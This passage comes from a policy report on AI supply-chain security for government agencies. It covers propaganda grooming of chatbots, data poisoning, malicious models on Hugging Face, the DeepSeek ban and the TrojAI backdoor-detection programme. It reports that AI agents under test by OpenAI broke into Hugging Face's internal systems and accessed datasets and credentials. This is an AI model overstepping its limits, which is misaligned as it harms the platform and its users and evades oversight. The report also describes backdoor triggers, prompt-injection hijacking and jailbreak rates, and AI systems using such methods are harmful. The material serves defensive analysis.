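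Data voids and deliberate manipulation can both contribute to Pravda links in models' answers. A network that automatically translates everything it finds into dozens of languages will fill many voids, whether or not anybody has chosen them. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to produce Pravda links across many types of question. That expectation makes less sense for web search, where an obscure site is most likely to appear when it has few competitors. They call their work preliminary, and because they asked questions only in English, they may have missed the languages in which voids are most common.

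### Audits from 2026

NewsGuard tested five more of the network's claims in January 2026, and chatbots repeated them half the time, according to Pplware. The result of such a small test depends heavily on which claims NewsGuard picked, so it does not show that chatbots have become worse since 2025.

Pplware also describes a test that matters more for intelligence work. France 24 journalists, repeating an experiment by Nordic reporters, asked Copilot whether a Dane had died in an attack on a flight school in Kryvyi Rih, Ukraine. Copilot correctly rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. One question to one chatbot is thin evidence, but it shows that a check in English can miss a failure in another language.

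The British think tank Demos looked beyond the Pravda network, examining 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned propaganda outlet that Yevgeny Prigozhin created. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported the claims, 31 percent used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52 percent refuted them.

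In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of 128 answers, the highest rate reported. GDI deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage.

| Audit | Subject of the questions | Answers | Share repeating or supporting the claims |
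|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 15 false claims spread by the network, asked in three ways | 450 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 neutral questions about famous and obscure claims | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned outlet | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI, 2026 | Subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% |

These rates cannot be used to compare how reliable chatbots are, because each team chose its own questions and scoring. They also do not measure how often an ordinary user would see a false claim. GDI's figure is the closest to a worst case, and it suggests that data voids are still a problem for newer models. When NDR's journalists put 30 queries to chatbots in 2026, only two answers cited Pravda, according to Centrum.cz.

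### The national-security argument

Shay Hershkovitz argues for treating data poisoning as a security threat in *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, written with support from Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry. Governments, Hershkovitz argues, increasingly rely on data and models they do not control. A hacker usually has to break into a protected system, and a propagandist has to get people's attention. Someone who poisons data needs to do neither, and can leave false material where an AI system is likely to collect it. An official who reads the system's summary may never see the original material.

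He adds that human analysts and AI systems increasingly learn from the same sources, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. An analyst who checks a model's answer against Wikipedia may therefore be reading the page that caused the model's error. The common-mode problem then extends to the person meant to catch the error.

Hershkovitz illustrates the danger with four cases, none of which shows harm to a government system:

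- **Tay (2016):** Users quickly changed the behaviour of Microsoft's public chatbot by talking to it. The victim was a company.
- **Wikipedia and LAION (2023):** The memorandum speaks of "manipulations" of both, but Carlini and colleagues made no Wikipedia edits and altered only their own copy of LAION-400M.
- **The Pravda network:** This is a real operation with links to Russia, but the audits tested commercial chatbots, not government systems.
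- **Warfarin (2018):** Researchers showed that small changes to medical data could mislead a model about doses of a blood-thinning drug. It was a research study, not an attack on a hospital.

The memorandum's claim that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" is fair if it means that somebody appears to be trying it, but this does not show that anyone has succeeded against a military or intelligence agency. The lack of a public case is only weak reassurance, because agencies might keep such a failure secret or not notice it. Hershkovitz's practical advice is stronger than his examples. He wants agencies to record where their data came from, run exercises in which analysts receive plausible but unreliable AI output, and plan for working when they cannot trust that output.

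### What an analyst would face

Suppose an analyst asks a commercial chatbot with web search about a rumour in Armenia. English-language newspapers have not covered it, and the few local reports are in a language the analyst cannot read. The chatbot finds the story on several Pravda sites, which look like separate sources but all copied the same Telegram post.

A chatbot that doesn't support a false claim may still do little to protect users from it. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers cited Pravda without supporting the false claim, but only one explicitly called a Pravda site a source of disinformation. About a third of the 30 presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". An analyst who read such an answer could treat an invented story as an open question and include it in a briefing. Asking a second chatbot might not settle the question, because both could be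 drawing on the same pages.

The network doesn't seem to concentrate on the places with the least coverage. In the American Sunlight Project's sample, the site for Guinea-Bissau published three articles in two days and the one for Cameroon published five. But even three articles may be enough to influence a model when there is little else to find about a place.

Unlike the users these audits imitate, intelligence analysts are trained to judge sources and often have access to secret reporting that a propagandist cannot flood. Nobody has published a test of whether these advantages protect them. The simplest precautions are to open the links, trace each story to its earliest version, and repeat the question in another language.

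A model on a closed network cannot search the public web, but it could still retrieve Pravda pages if the agency connects it to a collection of foreign news that contains them. GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites to exclude. That would suit most users, but an agency that studies Russia needs to read Russian propaganda. It would do better to keep those pages and have its software label them, so that an analyst can see when an answer depends on them. The software would still miss new domains and other outlets that repeat the same stories.

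## Hugging Face as a single point of distribution

An attacker who doesn't want to rely on web crawlers can instead publish a finished model, most obviously on Hugging Face. The site gives each model or dataset a description page and provides code libraries that download models by name. Anyone can open an account and upload files.

In September 2026 Nvidia, the chipmaker buying Hugging Face, counted more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users on the platform. The RUSI commentary's figure for February was 2.5 million models, so the platform was gaining well over 2,000 a day. Human reviewers could not keep up with that pace, and most of the checking is automatic.

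### How a model reaches a government network

On a computer with internet access, an engineer writes one line of code containing the model's name, and the library downloads and loads the files. A closed network needs an extra step. Cloudera, a data-software company, gives its customers a script that downloads a model from Hugging Face or Nvidia's catalogue and copies it into storage for the isolated system. The isolation still keeps intruders out, but anything hidden in the model enters the system with it.

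Some agencies never deal with Hugging Face because a supplier has chosen the model for them. In June 2026, Amazon's cloud division gained approval to offer federal agencies open-weight models from OpenAI and Nvidia for sensitive unclassified work, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The makers can send such models directly to Amazon without going through Hugging Face.

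The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, an American research centre that works for the military, relies on the hub more heavily. It built a 2-billion-parameter language model from open datasets and Hugging Face's tools, and can reuse the method for defence and intelligence models, according to Open Source For You's *Hugging Face Open Source Stack Fuels Johns Hopkins APL’s Defence AI Push* (2026). Congress evidently expects public models on classified networks too, since it passed a provision about them in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6603* summarises. Nobody has published a count of how many such models came from Hugging Face.

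### Malicious files and altered models

A downloaded model can contain ordinary malware, which runs when an engineer opens the file and might steal the passwords of the vehicle detector's engineers. Somebody can also alter the model's parameters, for example to add a backdoor, which could make the detector miss certain vehicles. A file altered this way can load normally and run no malicious code, so a check that catches malware will usually miss it.

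Many older model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file can include instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file, so malware can hide in it. In February 2024 researchers disclosed about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them, according to Cesarano and Monperrus.

In a review of attacks from 2026, the blog Hive Security describes a later attack that may have reached far more people. Somebody uploaded a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, copied OpenAI's description word for word, and added a script that silently installed data-stealing software on Windows computers. Within 18 hours the fake topped the hub's list of trending models, with over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes.

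Nobody knows how many of those downloads led to an infection. Attackers can inflate such counts with automated requests, which might explain how an unknown account reached the top of the list. Even an inflated count helps an attacker, because people tend to assume that somebody has already checked a popular model.

An attacker can also register a name that resembles a popular publisher's, or take over one that a real publisher has given up. The takeover works much like buying LAION's lapsed domains, since programs that request the model by its old name receive the new owner's file.

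Prompt Risk DB describes a case from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in which a researcher opened a Hugging Face account in a company's name. Employees assumed the account was official, joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and change. An attacker could have altered a model before the company's engineers downloaded it again.

All of these cases involved malicious code or a false identity. Altered parameters may be rarer or just harder to find. An investigator can find malware by reading a script, but cannot read parameters in the same way. A buyer also cannot verify a model by repeating its published training because, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, the result would not exactly match the original file.

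### Scanning, safer formats and signatures

Cisco says that it provides malware scanning for every public file on Hugging Face. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, publishes its own list of scanned models with the date of each one's last scan. On that list, BERT, a popular language model from Google, was last scanned in November 2025, while some obscure models have not been scanned since October 2024. An old scan is still informative if the file hasn't changed, though a newer scanner might find something the older one missed. Automatic vetting did not stop the fake OpenAI model from reaching first place.

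Hugging Face developed a safer file format, Safetensors, that prevents one kind of attack. It stores a model's parameters as plain numbers without instructions, so opening the file does not run any code. The format would not have protected people from the fake OpenAI model, because that model's malware was in a separate script. Some legitimate models also need scripts. Hugging Face's main library runs a model's own code only if the user turns on a setting called "trust_remote_code", and attackers try to persuade people to turn it on.

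Signing addresses false identities. A publisher signs the files with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed them and that nobody has changed them since. This would expose a fake OpenAI model if users knew OpenAI's real key and checked the signature. Many download programs ignored image hashes, however, so signatures may also go unchecked.

| Check | Malware in the files | False publisher | Change after release | Backdoor from the real publisher |
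|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware scan | Often catches it | No | Only if the change adds malware | No |
| Safetensors | Prevents it in the parameter file | No | No | No |
| Signature | Only if an outsider added it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tests of the model's behaviour | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

A careful agency could use all four and still accept a model with a backdoor.

### The July 2026 intrusion

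Users also have to trust that the hub sends them the files the publisher uploaded. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its models' role on 21 July. The intrusion matters to agencies mainly because someone with enough access could replace a popular model for everyone who downloads it.

An intruder gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services, including cloud credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). The company also checked its own published software and found it clean.

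Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and recommended that users replace their access tokens, which programs use to log in, and review recent account activity. This was sensible even without evidence of tampering, because a thief with a publisher's token may be able to change that publisher's models. Users had received similar advice in late May 2024, after an intruder accessed login secrets stored in Spaces, according to BeyondMachines' *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets*.

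*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a fuller account that the company published later. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected with the test they were taking. They also read some search records. The company found no effect on any other public model, dataset or package.

Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that these findings cover only what the investigators examined. No unauthorised package went out, but the intruder may have been able to send one. Still, the later, more thorough investigation supported the first announcement, so undetected tampering seems unlikely. An agency that had kept hashes of its earlier downloads could check for itself by comparing them with hashes of the hub's current files. Hashes stored only on the hub would be less reliable, because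 an intruder who could replace a model might also be able to replace its hash.

### Nvidia's purchase of the hub

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In early December the deal still needed regulators' approval, and the companies hoped to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would accept models from every developer and would not require anyone to use Nvidia's chips.

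Supporters say the purchase could help American open models compete with Chinese ones, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Nvidia was already the hub's largest contributor, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets, and says its engineers could make the site safer and more reliable. A richer owner could afford more scanning. The purchase also fits Lohn's advice to keep the main suppliers of shared resources American.

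The US Justice Department has asked whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use it against rivals. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* notes that such inquiries are not evidence of wrongdoing. Competition authorities in the US, UK, EU, France, South Korea and China had looked into Nvidia's business practices before the deal, according to Kirkwood's *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (2025).

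Nvidia could keep its promise and still favour its own products, for example by making models on Hugging Face run fastest on its chips. Rival chipmakers might then move their work elsewhere. That would make the site less dominant but spread models over more sites, each needing its own scanning.

Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) notes that the purchase would also give Nvidia information about which models are popular and which datasets its customers download. An intelligence agency might care about this more than most customers. If it downloaded several datasets of ship photographs and a model for reading Korean, its download history would reveal a good deal about its current work. Hugging Face can presumably see such records already, but unlike Nvidia, it doesn't sell chips to much of the AI industry.

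It is also unclear how long the promise of openness would last. When Huang left Nvidia on 12 November, observers wondered whether his successor would keep supporting open models, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* The board reinstated him 11 days later. A binding regulatory condition would be more dependable than an executive's promise.

Regulators' conditions can raise security concerns. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang confirmed that Nvidia had made a "nonpublic agreement" with China to win approval for its earlier purchase of the Israeli networking company Mellanox. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China*, the agreement restricted transfers of critical technology to the United States. This gives defence officials a reason to ask whether the Hugging Face purchase will also come with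 undisclosed terms.

Just Security's *Hiding in Plain Sight* argues that defence buyers should routinely ask who controls the projects and repositories they depend on. Its best example is XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. A contributor spent three years gaining authority to approve changes, then planted a backdoor. Automated security tools missed it, and a person discovered it in 2024 only because a computer was working unusually hard. The article proposes reviews of control and foreign influence for the most critical systems, and says existing law allows them.

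That contributor hid his purpose, whereas Nvidia is buying Hugging Face openly and under regulators' scrutiny. I see little reason to think the purchase makes tampering more likely. It does give Nvidia more power over who can distribute models and on what terms.

### The case for a government mirror

An agency with its own copies of the models it needs would be less vulnerable if Hugging Face changed owners. A mirror, a separate site that holds copies of selected files, could serve many agencies at once. Lohn proposed a similar repository of known-good versions, but no government appears to have announced one for models and datasets.

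The nearest American precedent is a software repository called Iron Bank, part of the Air Force's Platform One programme. It holds hardened container images, which are packages containing a program and what it needs to run. Staff scan the packages for vulnerabilities and patch them, and users can easily get the updates, according to Federal News Network (2024). There is no equivalent quick patch for a model with a backdoor. Amazon's government service offers a small selection of approved models, but its security approvals concern how well the service protects government data and don't establish that a model's training data was clean.

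With a mirror instead of separate downloads, specialists could confirm once that a file came from its real publisher, and every agency could rely on their work. If the publisher withdrew the original, as happened with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the mirror would still have a copy. The hub's owner would see the mirror's downloads but not which agency wanted each file. The greatest advantage is that the operator could record who took each file. It could then contact every agency that held a faulty dataset, whereas LAION had to appeal to unknown users to delete its own.

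After the July intrusion, Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident, because commercial models' safeguards had blocked its attempts to analyse the attack.

The main difficulty is deciding which models the mirror should include. No government could vet 2,000 new models a day, so the mirror's operator would have to choose a few, and engineers who couldn't find what they wanted would go back to Hugging Face. A short list would also push agencies towards the same models. If specialists missed a backdoor in one of them, many agencies would install that model, perhaps after less testing of their own because it had official approval. The mirror would reduce the risk from impostors and from later changes to files, but it could increase the risk that one dishonest publisher compromises many agencies at once.

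For that reason, a mirror should probably promise only that a file is the one its publisher released, and leave each agency to test the model for its own purpose. The mirror's operator would also have to decide whether to include Chinese models. US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyberspace operations, is building systems that can switch between models from any supplier or country. Its chief AI officer told Axios that the command's operators might want "an open-source made-in-China model" (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, 2026).

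## The ban on DeepSeek in US defence systems

Congress banned DeepSeek's AI from the Defense Department in Section 1532 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, and Cyber Command's operators would need special permission to use one of them. In January 2025 the White House confirmed that the National Security Council was reviewing DeepSeek's model, and by mid-February parts of the Defense Department had already taken steps against it, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

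### What Section 1532 requires

Section 1532 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, available in full from AGORA, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to "require the exclusion and removal" of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term covers any AI developed by DeepSeek, by High Flyer, the investment firm that funds DeepSeek, or by certain companies connected with High Flyer. Read literally, the deadline applied to the Secretary's order, so the section sets no date for completing the removal.

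The Secretary had the same 30 days to "consider issuing" guidance against other AI companies whose products he judged a risk to national security. He could choose among companies that meet at least one of these conditions:

- They are based in a "covered nation", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- One of those countries owns, controls or influences them, and nobody has put adequate safeguards in place.
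- They are on the 1260H list, the department's list of companies that it says help China's military.
- They are on the Consolidated Screening List, which the Commerce Department maintains for export controls and sanctions.

A Secretary who considered such guidance and decided against it would have complied.

Contractors may not use covered AI on department contracts. If the Secretary issues guidance against another company's AI, the same rule will apply to it. A contractor can still use DeepSeek in work for other customers. Hegseth's order against Anthropic made no such allowance.

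The ban can cover a company's AI even if the company has only a slight connection with High Flyer. It applies if High Flyer owns, funds or "supports" the company, or holds at least 20 percent of it "directly or indirectly". Because any amount of funding is enough, the 20 percent test probably matters most when High Flyer has bought shares from earlier investors and put no money into the company itself. Section 1532 does not explain how to count indirect holdings. If High Flyer owned half of a holding company that owned 30 percent of a start-up, multiplying the two stakes would give 15 percent, which is below the threshold, but a lawyer who treated the holding company as High Flyer's own would count all 30 percent.

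The Secretary can waive the bans case by case if he decides that a waiver is necessary for one of four purposes:

- scientifically valid research
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities that support national security
- mission-critical functions

The first two let the department study DeepSeek's models, for example to look for backdoors. The others could cover much of what a military does. The Secretary must take whatever steps he thinks necessary to reduce the risk from a waiver, but Section 1532 does not limit how long the waiver lasts or require him to tell Congress about it. Waiver rules are stricter under an older ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment in nuclear and homeland-defence systems. Those waivers last one year, and the Secretary must certify to Congress that he is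 removing the equipment, according to the Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a revision of the department's purchasing rules.

### Why it is not a ban on all Chinese AI

Several summaries describe a much wider ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the department may not use AI systems from any of the covered nations. *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), by the law firm WilmerHale, makes the same claim. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, defines "Covered AI" to include companies on the two government lists.

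The confusion probably comes from two similar terms. Section 1532 bans "covered artificial intelligence", but a "covered artificial intelligence company" is only a candidate for guidance. Kraus (2026) describes the difference correctly in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*.

Contractors who believe the wider version lose only the use of some models, and lawyers have good reason to advise caution. The Congressional Research Service's mistake could matter more because the agency writes for legislators, who might conclude that they have already dealt with every Chinese model.

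### What has followed

Nearly a year after the act passed, no guidance under Section 1532 appears to be public. When the department revised its supply-chain purchasing rules in June 2026, the Pentagon's covering memo did not list Section 1532 among the laws that the revision carried out. The department may still have issued an internal order. The contractor rule did not depend on such an order, since Congress addressed it to contractors directly, but contractors have had to work out for themselves what its terms mean.

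Section 6604 of the same act gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from intelligence agencies' national-security systems, including those that contractors run. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* shows that the standards must include exceptions for research and national-security purposes.

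Kraus points out that this is narrower than Section 1532, which covers all of DeepSeek's models. An agency that loaded DeepSeek's weights into its own software would arguably not be using the DeepSeek application. Section 1532 would still stop the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which belong to the Defense Department. The gap matters for agencies outside the department, such as the CIA.

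Neither section clearly distinguishes between using DeepSeek's online service and running its weights on a closed network. The online service sends users' questions to a Chinese company. An agency that runs the weights on a closed network avoids most of the risk of leaks and foreign control, though not the risk of a backdoor.

### How the ban applies to models with mixed origins

Section 1532 is fairly clear about a model that DeepSeek built and released under its own name, but much less clear about models with more than one developer.

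| Model | Does the mandatory ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own model on an American closed network | Yes |
| An American company's fine-tune of DeepSeek's weights | Unclear |
| An American model trained on DeepSeek's answers | Probably not |
| Alibaba's Qwen | No |

The ban covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". Suppose that an American company downloads a DeepSeek model, fine-tunes it to summarise military reports, and sells it under a new name. DeepSeek did most of the training, but the American company made the product, and the word "successor" does not settle which of them developed it. The ban's wording most naturally means that DeepSeek must have developed the successor too. V4 would then be a successor to V3, but the American company's product would not.

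In January 2025 DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama that it had fine-tuned on answers from its own R1 model. If a model's developer is whoever trained the original weights, Meta developed these versions and the ban does not cover them. If the developer is whoever trained the model last, the ban covers them but not an American company's fine-tune of a DeepSeek model. The ban would cover both only if "developed by" meant "developed wholly or partly by", and Congress did not use that wording.

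A court might still read the ban as covering fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek's models, since otherwise anyone could get round it with a little fine-tuning. This broad reading also makes more sense for security, because a backdoor can survive fine-tuning. A contractor would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading. Freshfields expects the department to make suppliers certify that they comply, and a false certificate could make them liable under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that deceive the government to get paid.

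A developer can put many questions to a DeepSeek model and train a different model on the answers, a method called distillation. The ban probably does not cover the new model, because it contains none of DeepSeek's parameters and Section 1532 does not mention training data. But a contractor who collects the answers as part of a defence project is using DeepSeek to perform the contract, which the section forbids. A contractor who downloads answers that somebody else collected is probably not violating the ban.

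That distinction makes little sense as a security measure, since the answers are the same in both cases. They could carry DeepSeek's political slant into the new model, and possibly the kind of data poisoning that Draganov and colleagues found hard to remove.

Alibaba, which develops Qwen, is based in China, so the Secretary had to consider guidance against its AI. The department added Alibaba to the 1260H list on 8 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist*. Even with the listing, Section 1532 does not ban Qwen unless the Secretary issues guidance.

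A different law has barred the department from signing new contracts with listed companies since 30 June 2026, according to Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect* (2026). But anyone can download Qwen's weights for free without signing a contract with Alibaba. From 2027 the restrictions will extend to listed companies' products bought through third parties. It is unclear whether that covers an American tool built on Qwen. The Pentagon's current rules exempt components from the contract ban, and a model inside a larger product might count as a component.

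Alibaba denies any military ties and is suing to get off the list. An injunction it won on 26 October blocks only a related rule that penalised contractors for sharing lobbyists with Alibaba. The company is still on the list, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*.

The General Services Administration proposed broader wording for civilian agencies in a draft contract clause in early 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines "American AI Systems" as those "developed and produced in the United States". The draft would forbid contractors to use foreign systems, including any AI component that a non-American entity made, developed or controls, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Because the draft covers components, it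 is much easier to argue that it bans fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek or Qwen. The wording would apparently also exclude models from companies in allied countries, such as France's Mistral. The law firm also complains that the draft does not explain when a system counts as "developed and produced" in the United States, so the problem of mixed origins would remain.

### What tests of DeepSeek's models found

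The main public evidence on the models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI systems. In autumn 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. Three of the results bear on security:

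- **Hijacking:** An AI agent that reads emails or websites may come across malicious instructions that an attacker has hidden there. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow such instructions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data.
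- **Jailbreaking:** Testers used known tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model then complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models, as BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports.
- **Censorship:** On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers that matched the Chinese Communist Party's views.

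The hijacking result should worry a defence agency most, because its AI agents would read foreign websites and captured documents, some written by people who want to mislead it. But "12 times" is only a ratio, so it could mean 12 percent against 1 percent or 60 percent against 5. Jailbreaking matters less when the only users are the agency's own staff, although an insider could exploit it.

CAISI is not a neutral party, since it carried out the evaluation under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which also aims to keep the United States ahead in AI. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it may have affected which comparisons the public heard about. An agency that wants its own copy of a model's weights would learn more from comparing DeepSeek with gpt-oss alone, the only American open-weight model in the evaluation.

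In April 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Developers have adopted DeepSeek's models quickly despite these weaknesses. Downloads rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January 2025 and CAISI's first evaluation, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The starting point was low, because few people outside China had heard of the company before that January. Download counts also do not show how many people kept using the models, but any downloaded copy could be fine-tuned and sold under another name.

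### Why these results do not prove a backdoor

None of these results is evidence that DeepSeek planted a backdoor. The headline findings in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concern performance, cost, security, adoption and censorship, and do not include a backdoor. Anyone can use hidden instructions to hijack a rather insecure model, whereas only someone who knows the trigger can use a backdoor. The most likely explanation for the poor security scores is that DeepSeek put less work into safety training than its American competitors did.

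Censorship looks a little more like a backdoor, because particular subjects trigger it and it may be intentional. An analyst who asked a DeepSeek model to summarise reports about Taiwan, for example, might get a slanted answer. But testers can find this behaviour by asking about subjects that Chinese censors are known to care about, whereas a competent saboteur would choose a trigger that nobody would think to try.

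For the same reason, CAISI's tests cannot clear DeepSeek, or the American models either.

### The Chinese military's use of Llama

American open-weight models may create the same dependence in China. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the work was unauthorised, but it could not take the weights back. Reuters did not establish that the army had put ChatBIT into service, so the case shows interest in American models but not necessarily reliance on them.

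Meta did not publish Llama 2's training data, so anyone at the Academy who worried about backdoors would have been unable to check that data, just as an American agency is with DeepSeek's.

This shared exposure might discourage some attacks. A government that poisoned a widely used dataset could damage models that its own armed forces rely on, which is one reason Lohn's proposal for an international dialogue has some chance of success. Shared exposure would do less to deter a backdoor in a finished model, because whoever planted it would know the trigger and could avoid using that model at home.

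### Excluding models by origin or testing each one

The best argument for excluding models by origin is that testing cannot settle whether a model has a backdoor. If nobody can tell from the parameters, a buyer has to consider whether the model's maker had a reason to plant one. The Chinese government has an obvious interest in subverting American military AI, and far more power over a company in China than over one in California. A contractor can also follow a rule based on a developer's name without the expense of running a laboratory.

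The department gives up fairly little by refusing DeepSeek. DeepSeek had an eight-month lag in 2026, and CAISI's first evaluation found that GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results. But GPT-5 mini is a closed model, so the cost comparison is less helpful to an agency that needs to hold the weights.

A ban that names particular companies goes out of date as others release capable models. In November 2025, a month before Section 1532 became law, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. Congress still named only DeepSeek and High Flyer. The Secretary could cover other companies' models through guidance, which may be why Congress let him issue it, but nobody outside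 the department can tell whether he seriously considered doing so.

Excluding Chinese developers also does not protect against poisoned web pages, which American developers collect for training too, or against an impostor who uploads a corrupted model under an American company's name.

Testing applies the same standard to every supplier, so an American model as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's would also fail. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will help the General Services Administration evaluate AI before federal agencies buy it. The Congressional Research Service notes that Section 1533 of the defence act requires the Defense Department to create a common framework for assessing models. Sections 1512 and 1513 cover the security of AI systems from any country. But testers must repeat their work for each new version, and they will always be better at finding weaknesses they know how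 to measure.

It therefore seems sensible to test every model for vulnerability to hijacking and for political slant, and to reserve bans based on a model's country of origin for systems in which a hidden backdoor could get people killed or expose secrets. Section 1532 does not distinguish between these systems and others. It bans DeepSeek from both payroll offices and targeting systems, and leaves Qwen available for both until the Secretary acts.

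Even a well-written ban depends on knowing what is inside a product. DeepSeek's weights would be harder to trace than Claude was, because anyone can rename them, fine-tune them and upload the result. Bills of materials would help if suppliers honestly recorded which models they built on. A buyer with access to a product's weights could also compare them with DeepSeek's published ones, since light fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. That comparison would not identify a model trained only on DeepSeek's answers.

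## TrojAI and the search for backdoors in finished models

An agency that receives a model without its training data cannot run the kind of test that Esfandiari and colleagues propose for poisoned datasets, so it has to look for backdoors in the finished model. The intelligence research agency IARPA paid several teams to find out how well this can be done through its TrojAI programme, which it announced in 2019 and started in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors.

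### How the competition worked

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe four competing teams. The chip designer Arm, the research institutes ICSI and SRI International, and the contractor Peraton led them, and university groups did much of the work. NIST ran the tests. With its partners it trained 19,264 models for the programme and put backdoors in about half of them. Each round went as follows:

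1. NIST published a set of models and said which ones had backdoors.
2. The teams used these to develop a detector, and submitted it as a piece of software.
3. NIST ran the software, without an internet connection, on models that the teams had never seen. For each model, the software had to give the probability of a backdoor.

The first rounds, in 2020, used image classifiers that recognised signs. The trigger might be a coloured polygon stuck on the sign, or a photo filter that tinted the whole picture. Later rounds used text classifiers, object detectors, agents that navigate simple games, and malware detectors. Language models followed in 2024, the largest with 9 billion parameters.

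The object detectors most resemble the imaginary vehicle detector. In one example, the model found every zebra in a photograph except the one with a small patch on it. A mark painted on a truck's roof would work the same way.

The programme's main score was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Unlike the AUC, a detection rate depends on how suspicious a model must look before the detector raises an alarm. Lowering that threshold catches more backdoors but also causes more false alarms.

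### Looking for traces in the weights

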